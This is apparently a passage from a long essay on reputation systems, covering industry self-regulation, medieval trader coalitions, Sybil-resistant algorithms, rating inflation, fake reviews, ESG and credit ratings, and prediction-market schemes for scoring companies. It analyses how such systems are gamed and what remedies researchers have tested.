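The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant, stands behind the institute. Rees calls it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Embarrassment alone was not always enough. Rees writes that the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but could not get its owner to solve the problems. The commission shut the plant down in 1987 after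 learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Keeping the ratings secret may make staff more open with inspectors, since their mistakes won't appear in the newspapers, but it also stops the public from using the ratings to judge a plant or the institute itself. The arrangement depends on a regulator that knows enough to notice when private pressure has failed.

Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. This claim is harder to test than the effect of Responsible Care, because every American company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no comparison group. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The electricity companies had an easier task than the chemical industry. There were fewer of them, and because regulation limited competition between them, they had less reason to hide safety methods from each other or save money in ways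 that hurt the others.

King and Lenox conclude from the comparison that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what members do and have no interest in covering it up. A trade association has difficulty punishing its members because competition law restricts it and its managers depend on the companies they would be punishing. Under Responsible Care, each company inspected itself and reported the results. The nuclear institute separated these roles, and a poor report could cost a company money or lead the regulator to intervene.

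### Merchants who kept a shared record

Groups may not need a regulator if exclusion is a severe enough penalty. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and left many letters in a Cairo synagogue. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members told each other which agents had cheated and refused to hire a cheat until he had compensated his victim.

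Greif also explained why a merchant would boycott an agent who had cheated someone else. Suppose an agent can steal 100 coins, and a merchant keeps him honest by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere. If the agent has a clean record, another merchant will hire him whenever a job ends, so at δ = 0.8 an extra 25 coins a year is enough. A known cheat would not be rehired, so if there is a one in four chance each year that his job will end for reasons other than cheating, he would need about 67 extra coins a year to stay honest. Merchants therefore save money by hiring agents with clean records, and don't have to make a sacrifice to punish the cheat.

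Scholars dispute whether the Maghribi traders worked this way. In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed. They pointed out that the traders used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif replied that year that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in controlling agents abroad. The letters may be compatible with some use of both courts and reputation. Greif's argument about wages does not depend on who is right, but the traders are weak evidence that reputation can replace courts altogether.

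Gossip becomes harder when merchants come from many cities and rarely meet the same partner twice. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1990) presents a model, inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, in which a private judge keeps a central record. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether his partner has ever failed to pay damages. If the partner then cheats him, he can take the case to the judge, who sets the damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but he records those who refuse, and other traders stop dealing with them.

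For example, suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to each trader and cheating brings in 25. Checking the record costs 1 and bringing a case costs 3. If the judge awards damages of 20, a cheat who pays ends up with only 5, and his victim gains 17 by going to the judge. At δ = 0.8, refusing to pay would save the cheat 20 but lose him future trade worth 36, so he pays. At δ = 0.6, his future trade is worth only 13.5. Damages must be at least 15 to make cheating unattractive, but he would refuse to pay that much, so the system fails.

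The judge's rules also give traders a reason to pay for maintaining the record. Only a trader who has paid to check his partner's record can bring a case. If he skips the check to save the fee, he loses this protection and his partner can cheat him safely. This would not work if traders could learn the record's contents for free and still bring a case.

### Trusting those with the most to lose

A judge who keeps the only record could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to damage his reputation. Milgrom, North and Weingast considered this danger, which applies to any intermediary between buyers and sellers. Lie-Panis, André and Miton explain in *Professionals of trust* why adding an intermediary can still make trade safer. An intermediary who handles many people's business risks losing all of it by cheating once.

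For example, a fisherman might sell one fish a week for 20 euros. A fresh fish costs him 15 euros to supply, and an old one costs nothing. If he sells an old fish, he saves 15 euros that week but loses the 5 euros of profit he would have made every week afterwards. He therefore stays honest only if his weekly discount factor δ is at least 0.75.

Now suppose a shop sells fish for four such fishermen. It keeps 4 euros from each sale, spends 3 on checking that the fish is fresh, and pays the fisherman only if it is. The shop could save 3 euros by skipping a check, but if the buyer got an old fish, the shop would lose future profits of 1 euro on each of four fish a week. It therefore has a reason to check every fish if its δ is at least 0.43. The shop can be much less patient than the fisherman and still deserve trust. Its advantage comes from the number of sales it would lose, so it doesn't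 need to be any better at judging fish.

The shop takes most of the fishermen's profit, since each now earns only 1 euro per fish. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, intermediaries leave suppliers worse off if buyers would have trusted the suppliers anyway, and better off if direct trade would have collapsed. This benefit disappears when there are as many intermediaries as suppliers, because each intermediary then has no more business to lose than a supplier does.

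Lie-Panis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Airbnb, which could hide bad reviews but would risk losing business from all its listings if people found out. Similarly, an industry might have a few inspectors whose income depends on many companies' customers trusting their reports. The model assumes that these customers would stop using a dishonest intermediary, and it doesn't cover inspectors whose income depends on pleasing the companies they inspect.

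The model also leaves out market power. When there are fewer intermediaries, each has more business to lose, but customers have fewer alternatives. If only one fish shop remains in town and buyers catch it selling old fish, they may keep shopping there because they trust the fishermen even less. The shop can then abuse the most valuable reputation in town without losing many customers.

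## How reputation scores are gamed and distorted

An online seller can leave complaints behind by opening a new account in minutes, whereas a shop that sells old fish can't easily escape its reputation because moving is expensive. The online seller can also write his own praise or make unhappy customers afraid to complain. Scores can become misleading even when nobody sets out to cheat.

### Starting again under a new name

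Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by taking a new identity. If the bootmaker could return each year under a new name and still charge 70 euros, he would earn 50 euros a pair on poor boots and 10 on good ones. At δ = 0.8, a new name would have to cost him 50 euros next year to cancel the 40 euros he gains by cheating today.

Customers can impose this cost by distrusting all newcomers. As in Shapiro's model, a new bootmaker then has to sell good boots at a loss in his first year, which leaves him 50 euros a pair worse off than an established one. The town could instead charge 50 euros to register a name, which would let customers trust newcomers from the start. Either way, honest newcomers pay as much as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

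In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can change their names. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. They proved that no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation if players live for a limited time and occasionally make mistakes. A new bootmaker's low prices at least benefit customers, but in this game the poor treatment wastes some of what the two players could have gained together. If a tenth of players are new, 18 percent of random meetings are between a newcomer and an established player.

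An entry fee avoids this waste but shuts out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person a single permanent name, which requires an intermediary that everyone trusts to check identities.

Australia has tried something similar with company directors. Some owners liquidate a company to escape its debts and carry on the same business through a new one. In 2018, the accounting firm PwC estimated that this cost the country between 2.9 and 5.1 billion Australian dollars a year. Since 2021, directors have had to verify their identity and keep one ID number for life. This makes it easier to trace a director from one failed company to the next, but an owner can still ask a friend to act as director.

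### Inventing supporters

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to raise or lower a reputation. The simplest defence is again to make accounts harder to create, for example by charging a fee or requiring a puzzle that is difficult for computers. Traupman points out that a requirement strict enough to stop attackers may also discourage honest users.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no formula can prevent manipulation through fake accounts if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of recommendations and not on who made them. An attacker can invent a copy of the entire network, including its most respected member. Because the copy has the same pattern of recommendations as the original, the invented member gets the same top score.

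A formula can resist the attack if it measures trust from one person's point of view. Suppose Eva wants to know how far to trust Hugo, whom she has never met. She trusts Finn up to 5 points and Gita up to 3. Finn trusts Hugo up to 2 points, and Gita trusts him up to 4. If the formula passes Eva's trust along these links without exceeding any link's limit, 2 points reach Hugo through Finn and 3 through Gita, which gives him a score of 5. Inventing a hundred friends who trust him completely wouldn't raise his score, because Eva's trust can reach them only through Hugo.

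This maximum-flow method has two weaknesses. Hugo can give each of his invented friends his own score of 5, so if Eva lets everyone with a score of 5 vote, he gets a hundred extra votes. To prevent this, she would have to limit the combined trust of the invented friends. Gita can also overtake Hugo by withdrawing her recommendation of him, which reduces his score to 2 while hers remains 3. Eva can prevent this by counting only the strongest single path to each person, since nobody who depends on Gita's recommendation can then rank above her. But Eva then ignores every recommendation outside that path.

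Eva's scores are also hers alone, and an honest stranger whom none of her contacts know gets zero. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks, instead gives each member a single score that everyone uses. Members divide their trust among those who have sent them genuine files. The algorithm repeatedly passes trust along these links until each member's share stops changing. In each round, it returns a fixed portion of all trust to a few members chosen in advance.

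Suppose Eva is the only member chosen in advance, and 20 percent of all trust returns to her each round. She divides her trust equally between Finn and Gita, and Finn divides his equally between Eva and Gita. Gita gives half to Eva, 40 percent to Finn and 10 percent to Hugo. If Hugo gives all his trust to Eva, he ends up with 2.2 percent of the total. If he creates a fake member and the two trust only each other, he ends up with 5.7 percent and the fake member with 4.6 percent.

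So false identities still help Hugo, but the portion of trust that returns to Eva limits how much. Without that portion, trust would keep entering his circle and never leave, until he and his friend had all of it. In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust significantly reduced the number of fake files, even when malicious members worked together. But EigenTrust gives considerable power to whoever chooses the first trusted members.

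Later designs also try to limit the gains from an attack. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between a reputation system's generality, its resistance to Sybil attacks and its ability to run without a trusted authority. MeritRank tolerates false identities but reduces what they can earn. Open systems without such limits can fail badly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour among 59 to 91 percent of reviewers in a public registry for AI agents, depending on the blockchain.

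### Retaliation and silence

Real customers can also leave misleading ratings. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and the site published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore answer a complaint with a bad rating, which could hurt the buyer later because many buyers also sold things.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When buyer and seller both left an unfavourable rating, the seller rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating took a median of 0.77 days to do so if the buyer had complained, and 2.98 days if the buyer had praised them.

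Fear of retaliation probably kept many buyers from reporting bad experiences. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, yet Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of transactions. But the chance to return a rating also encouraged people to report good experiences. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70 percent of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 percent of transactions, but both did in 64 percent.

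Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies with 192 students in Cologne. The students bid for goods in auctions, and each seller chose the quality of the goods after learning the price. Under the first remedy, neither side could see the other's rating before submitting their own. The second kept the original system but let buyers add another rating that sellers could not see before rating the buyer.

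| | Original system | Blind ratings | Extra rating by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Increase in the total gains from trade | – | 16% | 27% |

Only the 27 percent increase was statistically significant. Blind ratings made buyers more willing to criticise mediocre goods, but fewer people left ratings. The extra rating made buyers just as honest, with little loss of participation. However, a seller can then have two conflicting scores, and newcomers may not know which to believe.

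A website for hiring programmers provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. After it introduced blind ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings.

eBay chose the extra rating, and in 2008 it also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016) that buyers then became more satisfied, although sellers were no more likely to leave the site. Existing sellers had apparently started to behave better. The cost is that sellers can no longer use ratings to warn each other about dishonest buyers.

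Missing ratings can be informative. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive one negative rating, but one has 90 positive ratings and the other only 50. Their shares of positive ratings are almost identical (98.9 and 98 percent), yet the second seller probably has more customers who were unhappy but said nothing. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis instead divided positive ratings by all sales. They then ran an experiment in which eBay ranked sellers who did better on this measure higher in some buyers' search results. Those buyers were more likely to return to eBay. But if sellers knew about the measure, they would have a reason to pester every customer for praise.

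### Why ratings drift upwards

Ratings can be dishonest even when retaliation is prevented, if people are reluctant to hurt those they rate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and neither side sees the other's rating before submitting its own. The share of jobs that earned five stars still rose from 33 to 85 percent.

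Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of what employers thought. They trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. By this measure, more than half of the increase in ratings over six years came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The estimate may be too low, because employers may also have become more generous in their wording.

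The site also began asking employers for a private rating that neither freelancers nor other employers would see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28.4 percent publicly gave that person at least four stars. Private ratings fell over the period, while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

After ten months, the site started publishing averages of these private ratings. Freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating, so employers had little reason to fear retaliation. But the ratings immediately began to rise, while the written reviews changed little. Many employers apparently didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects.

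This reluctance makes ratings rise further over time. A three-star rating does little harm when most people have three stars. As more employers give four or five, three stars become damaging, so considerate employers give four, and soon four stars are damaging as well.

Filippas and colleagues found rising scores in four other marketplaces and consider it an open question whether anyone can design a system that prevents the rise. A site could limit how many top ratings each employer can give, but an employer who hired five excellent freelancers would then have to mark some of them down. Keeping ratings private helps only if they have no consequences or employers don't know about the consequences.

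### Buying praise

Sellers who can't wait for good ratings can buy them. On Amazon, many recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. A reviewer orders the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price. Because the reviewer bought the product, the review looks genuine.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) collected data from these groups and followed the products on Amazon. Bought reviews raised average ratings for a short time. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to test whether bought reviews also raised sales, and found a large effect. About half of the reviews for these products eventually disappeared, but only after more than 100 days on average, which gave sellers time to profit.

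Most of the products with fake reviews were probably poor, because when sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Fake reviews would do customers little harm if sellers bought them just to get good new products noticed.

Language models have made fake reviews easier to write. In 2024, The Transparency Company, which makes software for detecting fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14 percent likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million reviews. These figures are uncertain, because AI-written reviews are hard to recognise. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to distinguish real reviews from ones written by a language model. The participants were right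 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing, and language models did no better.

Fake reviews may be easier to detect by looking at who reviews what than by reading the text. Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* explains that products that buy reviews have to use a fairly small pool of willing reviewers, so the same people review the same suspicious products. Software can find these clusters, but only while convincing accounts are scarce. AI can write a thousand reviews, but a seller still needs a separate account with a plausible purchase history to post each one.

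### When looking honest requires the wrong action

Even an accurate record can give an honest person a reason to act badly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a model in which an expert's wish to look good destroys all the benefit of hiring him.

Suppose half of all broken cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. After paying the bill, a driver is 100 euros better off if he got the right repair and 200 euros worse off if he got the wrong one. Honest mechanics want to do the right repair, but dishonest ones always replace the engine, which leaves drivers 50 euros worse off on average. Drivers therefore hire a mechanic only if they think the chance that he is dishonest is at most two thirds. They can see which repairs he has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

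Now suppose drivers think there is a 60 percent chance that a mechanic is dishonest. He is in fact honest, and he finds that a car needs a new engine. If he replaces it, their suspicion rises to 75 percent and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he proves he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one. So if he cares enough about future business, he does the tune-up, even though the car still won't run.

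Drivers can predict this. A mechanic who always does a tune-up is wrong half the time, so he also costs them 50 euros on average, and they don't hire him. They also don't hire a mechanic when their suspicion is above 50 percent, because one new engine would raise it past two thirds, so he would only do tune-ups. A mechanic under more than 33 percent suspicion then can't risk replacing an engine either, because that would raise suspicion above 50 percent and nobody would hire him again. By the same reasoning, the limit falls to 20 percent, then to 11, and so on. An honest mechanic who is patient enough can therefore lose all his customers over even a slight suspicion, and without customers he can't prove them wrong.

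If the mechanic cared only about the car in front of him, he would do the right repair and drivers would hire him at 60 percent. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, calls this kind of effort "pandering". Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when customers also have long-run interests. A taxi company, for example, might risk a few bad repairs to find out whether it can trust a mechanic with its whole fleet. Someone could also inspect the old engines, but drivers would have to pay for that.

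After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each surgeon and hospital, surgeons began operating on healthier patients, and the results for sicker patients got worse. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) found this by comparing the two states with others. The published figures allowed for how ill patients were, but doctors often know about risks that the statistics miss. Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by avoiding patients with such risks, even if those patients needed the operation.

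### Company ratings that disagree

Few customers can judge how a large company treats its workers or the environment, so specialist agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Investors use these ratings to choose shares. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies. The correlation between any two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

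They divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency considers political lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
| Measurement | One agency judges working conditions by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Weights | Both agencies measure pollution, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Investors can correct for different weights if the agencies publish them, but this would remove very little of the disagreement, because most of it is about what a company has done. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others, so the agency's overall impression of the company may influence its individual judgements.

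When agencies disagree this much, a company that cuts its pollution can't be sure its ratings will improve, and one that does nothing can advertise its most favorable rating. Requiring companies to disclose more may not help. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, perhaps because the agencies had more information to interpret differently. Rönn's reputational market is partly an attempt to replace such ratings with forecasts that people can check.

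### Credit ratings that were wrong together

Credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay, agree much more closely. Berg and colleagues give a correlation of 0.99 between ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies. This is partly because the agencies are all trying to predict the same thing, and everyone can later see whether a borrower repaid.

But agencies can also agree because they make the same mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest rating, triple-A, to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. They relied on similar assumptions about house prices, which then fell across the country. According to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that Congress set up, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Checking a second agency's rating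 would have given an investor little protection.

The agencies also had a reason to give high ratings, because the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could go to another agency. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie measured the effect of such payments in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

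Making investors pay again would remove this incentive, but each investor would prefer to learn the rating from someone who had already bought it. Alternatively, companies could still provide the money but not choose who rates them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of this on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

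## Markets that forecast a company's conduct and score it

Like credit ratings, company scores in Rönn's reputational market would rest on forecasts that people can later check. A company's score would be a weighted sum of traders' forecasts of the good and harm it will do, and suppliers and investors would look at the score before dealing with the company.

The main attraction of these markets is that traders can react to early signs, so a company's score can fall before anyone is hurt. An ordinary record lists only what a company has already done, which is little help if the first serious offence is a catastrophe. If an AI company's whole safety team resigned, for example, traders might raise their estimate of the chance that its model will help terrorists, which would lower the company's score.

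### From values to a score

The process starts with a survey of what participants value for its own sake. Each participant also proposes ways to measure it, such as people's ratings of their own well-being or an existing index of political freedom. Rönn wants several measures for each value, so that a company can't improve its score by manipulating a single number. The answers determine how much each measure counts. Distant harms may not count for much. In a survey he cites of over 2,100 people, 37 percent rated personal agency as very important, but only 19 percent gave high importance to reducing suffering worldwide.

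Traders then forecast the company's effect on each measure. In Rönn's example, they expect an invented company, BigOil, to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and to cost people 1,053 years of healthy life through pollution. If each million tonnes has a weight of 0.05 and each thousand years a weight of 0.10, the total is

0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.10 = 0.1203.

A higher figure means more harm, although Rönn elsewhere calls a bad score "low". The two usages are consistent if harms count as negative, which would make BigOil's score −0.1203. The score also depends on a company's size. If BigOil split into two equal companies, each would score about −0.06, even though their combined pollution would be the same as before. A fair comparison between companies would therefore have to account for how much each produces.

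Betting can improve the forecasts but not the weights. Suppose a second company emits 2 million tonnes but causes the loss of only 100 years of healthy life. With the weights above, it scores −0.11, slightly better than BigOil. If the two weights are swapped, it scores about −0.21 and BigOil −0.08. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt pointed out that bookmakers' odds converge because anyone can profit from a difference between them, but differences in values offer no such profit. Rönn agreed, and hoped that competing markets with different weights would still reach similar scores. Part of the disagreement between ESG ratings would then disappear, because its largest source is how agencies measure conduct.

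Traders also can't settle a bet on BigOil's emissions if BigOil never publishes them. Rönn would let participants vote on which disclosures would most change their forecasts. Publishing one of these would temporarily raise a company's score, while withholding it would bring a penalty that grows as the bet's settlement date approaches. But if BigOil knows that an honest report would raise the emissions forecast from 0.3 to 2.3 million tonnes and lower its score by 0.10, it would stay silent unless the boost and the penalty together exceeded 0.10, or traders already assumed the worst.

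### A chain of refusals

A score has no effect unless someone acts on it. Rönn looks for "governance nodes", which are suppliers, investors or skilled workers whose refusal could stop a dangerous project. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he explains that advanced AI depends on chips designed by roughly two companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

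Under his rule, anyone who deals with a low scorer lowers their own score. Suppose traders think an invented company, Irresponsible AI, is likely to enable a terrorist attack. TSMC stops selling it chips, because TSMC could lose its access to ASML's machines if its own score fell. If TSMC hesitates, ASML puts pressure on it, because ASML needs money from pension funds that also look at scores. Irresponsible AI must then change its conduct or lose to competitors that can still buy chips.

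This directly addresses second-order free riding, because a company that leaves the punishment to others now gets a bad score too. But refusing to deal with a cheat still costs a company money, whereas a Shunner in Panchanathan and Boyd's model keeps what it would have given in help. So the supplier must stand to lose more by selling to the cheat than by refusing.

Let m be TSMC's yearly profit from the reckless customer, D the yearly profit it would lose if ASML cut it off, and e the chance that ASML does so the year after a sale. TSMC would rather drop the customer than sell for another year if

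δeD > m.

If m is $2 billion, D is $10 billion and δ is 0.8, TSMC drops the customer when it thinks the chance of being cut off is above one quarter. If the customer brings in $8 billion a year instead, TSMC wouldn't prefer to drop it even if the cut-off were certain.

If e is zero, TSMC keeps every profitable customer. Likewise, ASML keeps selling to TSMC if it expects no reaction from its own investors. A chain in which nobody enforces anything is therefore stable, like universal refusal in the donation game, even if every score is accurate. When everyone expects enforcement, it costs ASML nothing, because TSMC gives in before ASML has to act. This works only if TSMC believes that ASML would give up one of its largest customers over someone else's conduct.

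Like stern judging, the rule condemns anyone who helps a bad party, so it too depends on everyone agreeing about who is bad. Competing markets would allow for people's different values but would also produce different verdicts. If one market rated Irresponsible AI dangerous and another rated it harmless, TSMC could cite the second and keep selling.

### Who cares first

Rönn acknowledged on The Jim Rutt Show that each company in the chain cares about its score only if the next one does, so at some point somebody has to care for another reason. He suggested consumers or pension funds. According to Rönn, pension funds in OECD countries manage $51 trillion, probably about half of the world's total. They also need the economy to be in good shape when their members retire.

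A fund that owns shares in many companies also has a financial reason to care how each one behaves. Suppose reckless conduct earns one company an extra 2 billion dollars but does 20 billion dollars of damage to other companies. A fund that owns 0.1 percent of every company gains 2 million and loses 20 million, so it would be 18 million better off if the conduct stopped. But if a campaign to stop it costs 30 million, the fund would rather leave it to another fund. Two such funds could profitably share the cost, so pension funds need a way to act together.

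Their threat may also be weak. If a pension fund sells its shares in ASML, someone else buys them, and ASML loses money only if it then has to pay more for capital. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that when investors sell the shares of companies with poor ratings, the companies' cost of capital rises too little to affect their decisions. Funds that keep their shares and vote against the directors may have more influence.

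### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Rönn took the idea from futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson developed from his 1999 article on decision markets. Citizens vote on what they want to achieve, traders bet on how well each policy would achieve it, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. Rönn would use markets to judge organisations instead of choosing between policies. But once suppliers act on a score, their decisions affect the harm that traders are forecasting.

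Suppose the risk that a company called Irresponsible AI enables an attack is 6 percent if TSMC sells it chips and 3.5 percent if TSMC doesn't, and TSMC drops any customer whose forecast risk is above 5 percent. If traders expect TSMC to drop the company, they forecast 3.5 percent, and TSMC keeps selling. If they expect TSMC to keep selling, they forecast 6 percent, and TSMC drops the company. Neither forecast can be right. The problem is smaller if a low score has only mild consequences, such as a slightly more expensive loan, because these barely change the risk.

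The usual solution is a pair of conditional markets. In one, traders bet on whether an attack will happen if TSMC keeps selling, and in the other, on whether it will happen if TSMC stops. After TSMC decides, traders in the market whose condition wasn't met get their money back. The difference between the two prices seems to show how much selling the chips would change the likelihood of an attack, but it can be badly misleading.

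Suppose half of all companies like Irresponsible AI are careless, and only TSMC can tell which ones. Chips raise the risk of an attack from 6 to 10 percent at a careless company, and from 1 to 2 percent at a careful one. TSMC drops 80 percent of careless companies and 10 percent of careful ones. Traders who know these percentages will put the risk at 5.4 percent if TSMC stops selling and 3.5 percent if it continues. Dropping the company appears to increase the risk, although it would reduce the risk at either kind of company. The prices are correct as forecasts, because a company that TSMC drops is probably careless.

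### The 2025 debate over causes

In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, and bets on the other coin are cancelled. A trader should pay more for coin B, although it is less likely to land heads, because he will get his money back if others discover that it always lands tails and its price falls below coin A's. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule for such bets can always make people bid what they believe.

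Bolton Bailey then ran a version of this with real traders. A day before the market closed, he told them which kind of coin B was. Until then, they had bid far more for coin B.

Hanson had already listed the problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, along with thin trading and traders who want to bias the price. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepted that prices in both of Dynomight's coin examples were badly biased, but he blamed the order of events, because new information appeared after traders set the price and before someone decided. If the decision immediately follows the price, there is no new information to distort it. When the timing is uncertain, traders can bet at each step on a third option, which is to wait.

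In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends also letting people with inside information trade. In the chip example, bets by TSMC's staff would then reveal whether the company is careless. The prices would move to either 10 and 6 percent or 2 and 1 percent, and both pairs correctly show that dropping the company reduces the risk. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market would otherwise approve.

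*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes these remedies. Suppose someone proposes a huge bronze bull in Times Square, which would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. Traders may think the market would approve such a waste only if other traders had good news about the economy. They then expect a better economy if the bull is built, so the forecast for building it rises and the market approves it. This bias comes from traders' beliefs about each other, so it can arise even if officials keep no secrets. Deciding 5 percent of cases by coin flip barely helps. If approval coincides with a strong economy 90 percent of the time, the coin flips reduce this only to 88 percent.

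Organisers could instead settle bets only in the randomly decided cases, where approval is not evidence about the economy. But this makes manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a contractor who bids up the forecast for its own proposal. If officials randomly decide 1 percent of cases and usually follow the prices in the rest, the contractor wins about 79 percent of the time and risks its money 0.5 percent of the time. It could profitably stake up to about 160 times what the contract is worth. Random decisions would also be hard to justify for dangerous technology, because TSMC would sometimes have to supply a company it considered reckless.

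Hanson's remedies seem adequate when one decision-maker reads the price and acts immediately. They are harder to apply to a supply chain, because TSMC, ASML and the pension funds decide at different times, and traders know that each has its own information.

### The price of a better forecast

A company with a bad score can also bet on itself. Suppose traders can bet on whether a company will cause a serious accident this year. A "yes" share pays 1 dollar if it does, and a "no" share pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. An automatic market maker holds 900 yes shares and 100 no shares, and sells yes shares at 100/(900 + 100), or 10 cents. After each trade it adjusts its prices so that the product of the two holdings stays the same.

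If the company spends 408 dollars on 439 "no" shares, it halves the forecast risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, and it makes a profit if no accident happens. Even if the true risk is 10 percent, it loses only 13 dollars on average. Another trader who pushes the price back can expect to earn the same 13 dollars, which doesn't pay for much research. Even if the market maker held a thousand times as many shares, the company would lose only about 13,000 dollars on average.

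Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses the same pricing rule. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points, or do nothing. Each bet cost at most 2 dollars, based on the rate at which users could convert the site's currency into charitable donations. The bets contained no information, but the 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Other traders may have taken the new prices as a sign that someone had information about the outcome.

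Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more activity, or a question that also appeared on another forecasting site. The average market had only 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets. A reputational market would need forecasts on many measures for thousands of companies, so most of its questions might attract even fewer traders.

Earlier laboratory experiments were more encouraging. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation had no effect. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Oprea showed in a model that manipulators can improve forecasts, because they lose money to informed traders, which gives people a reason to become informed.

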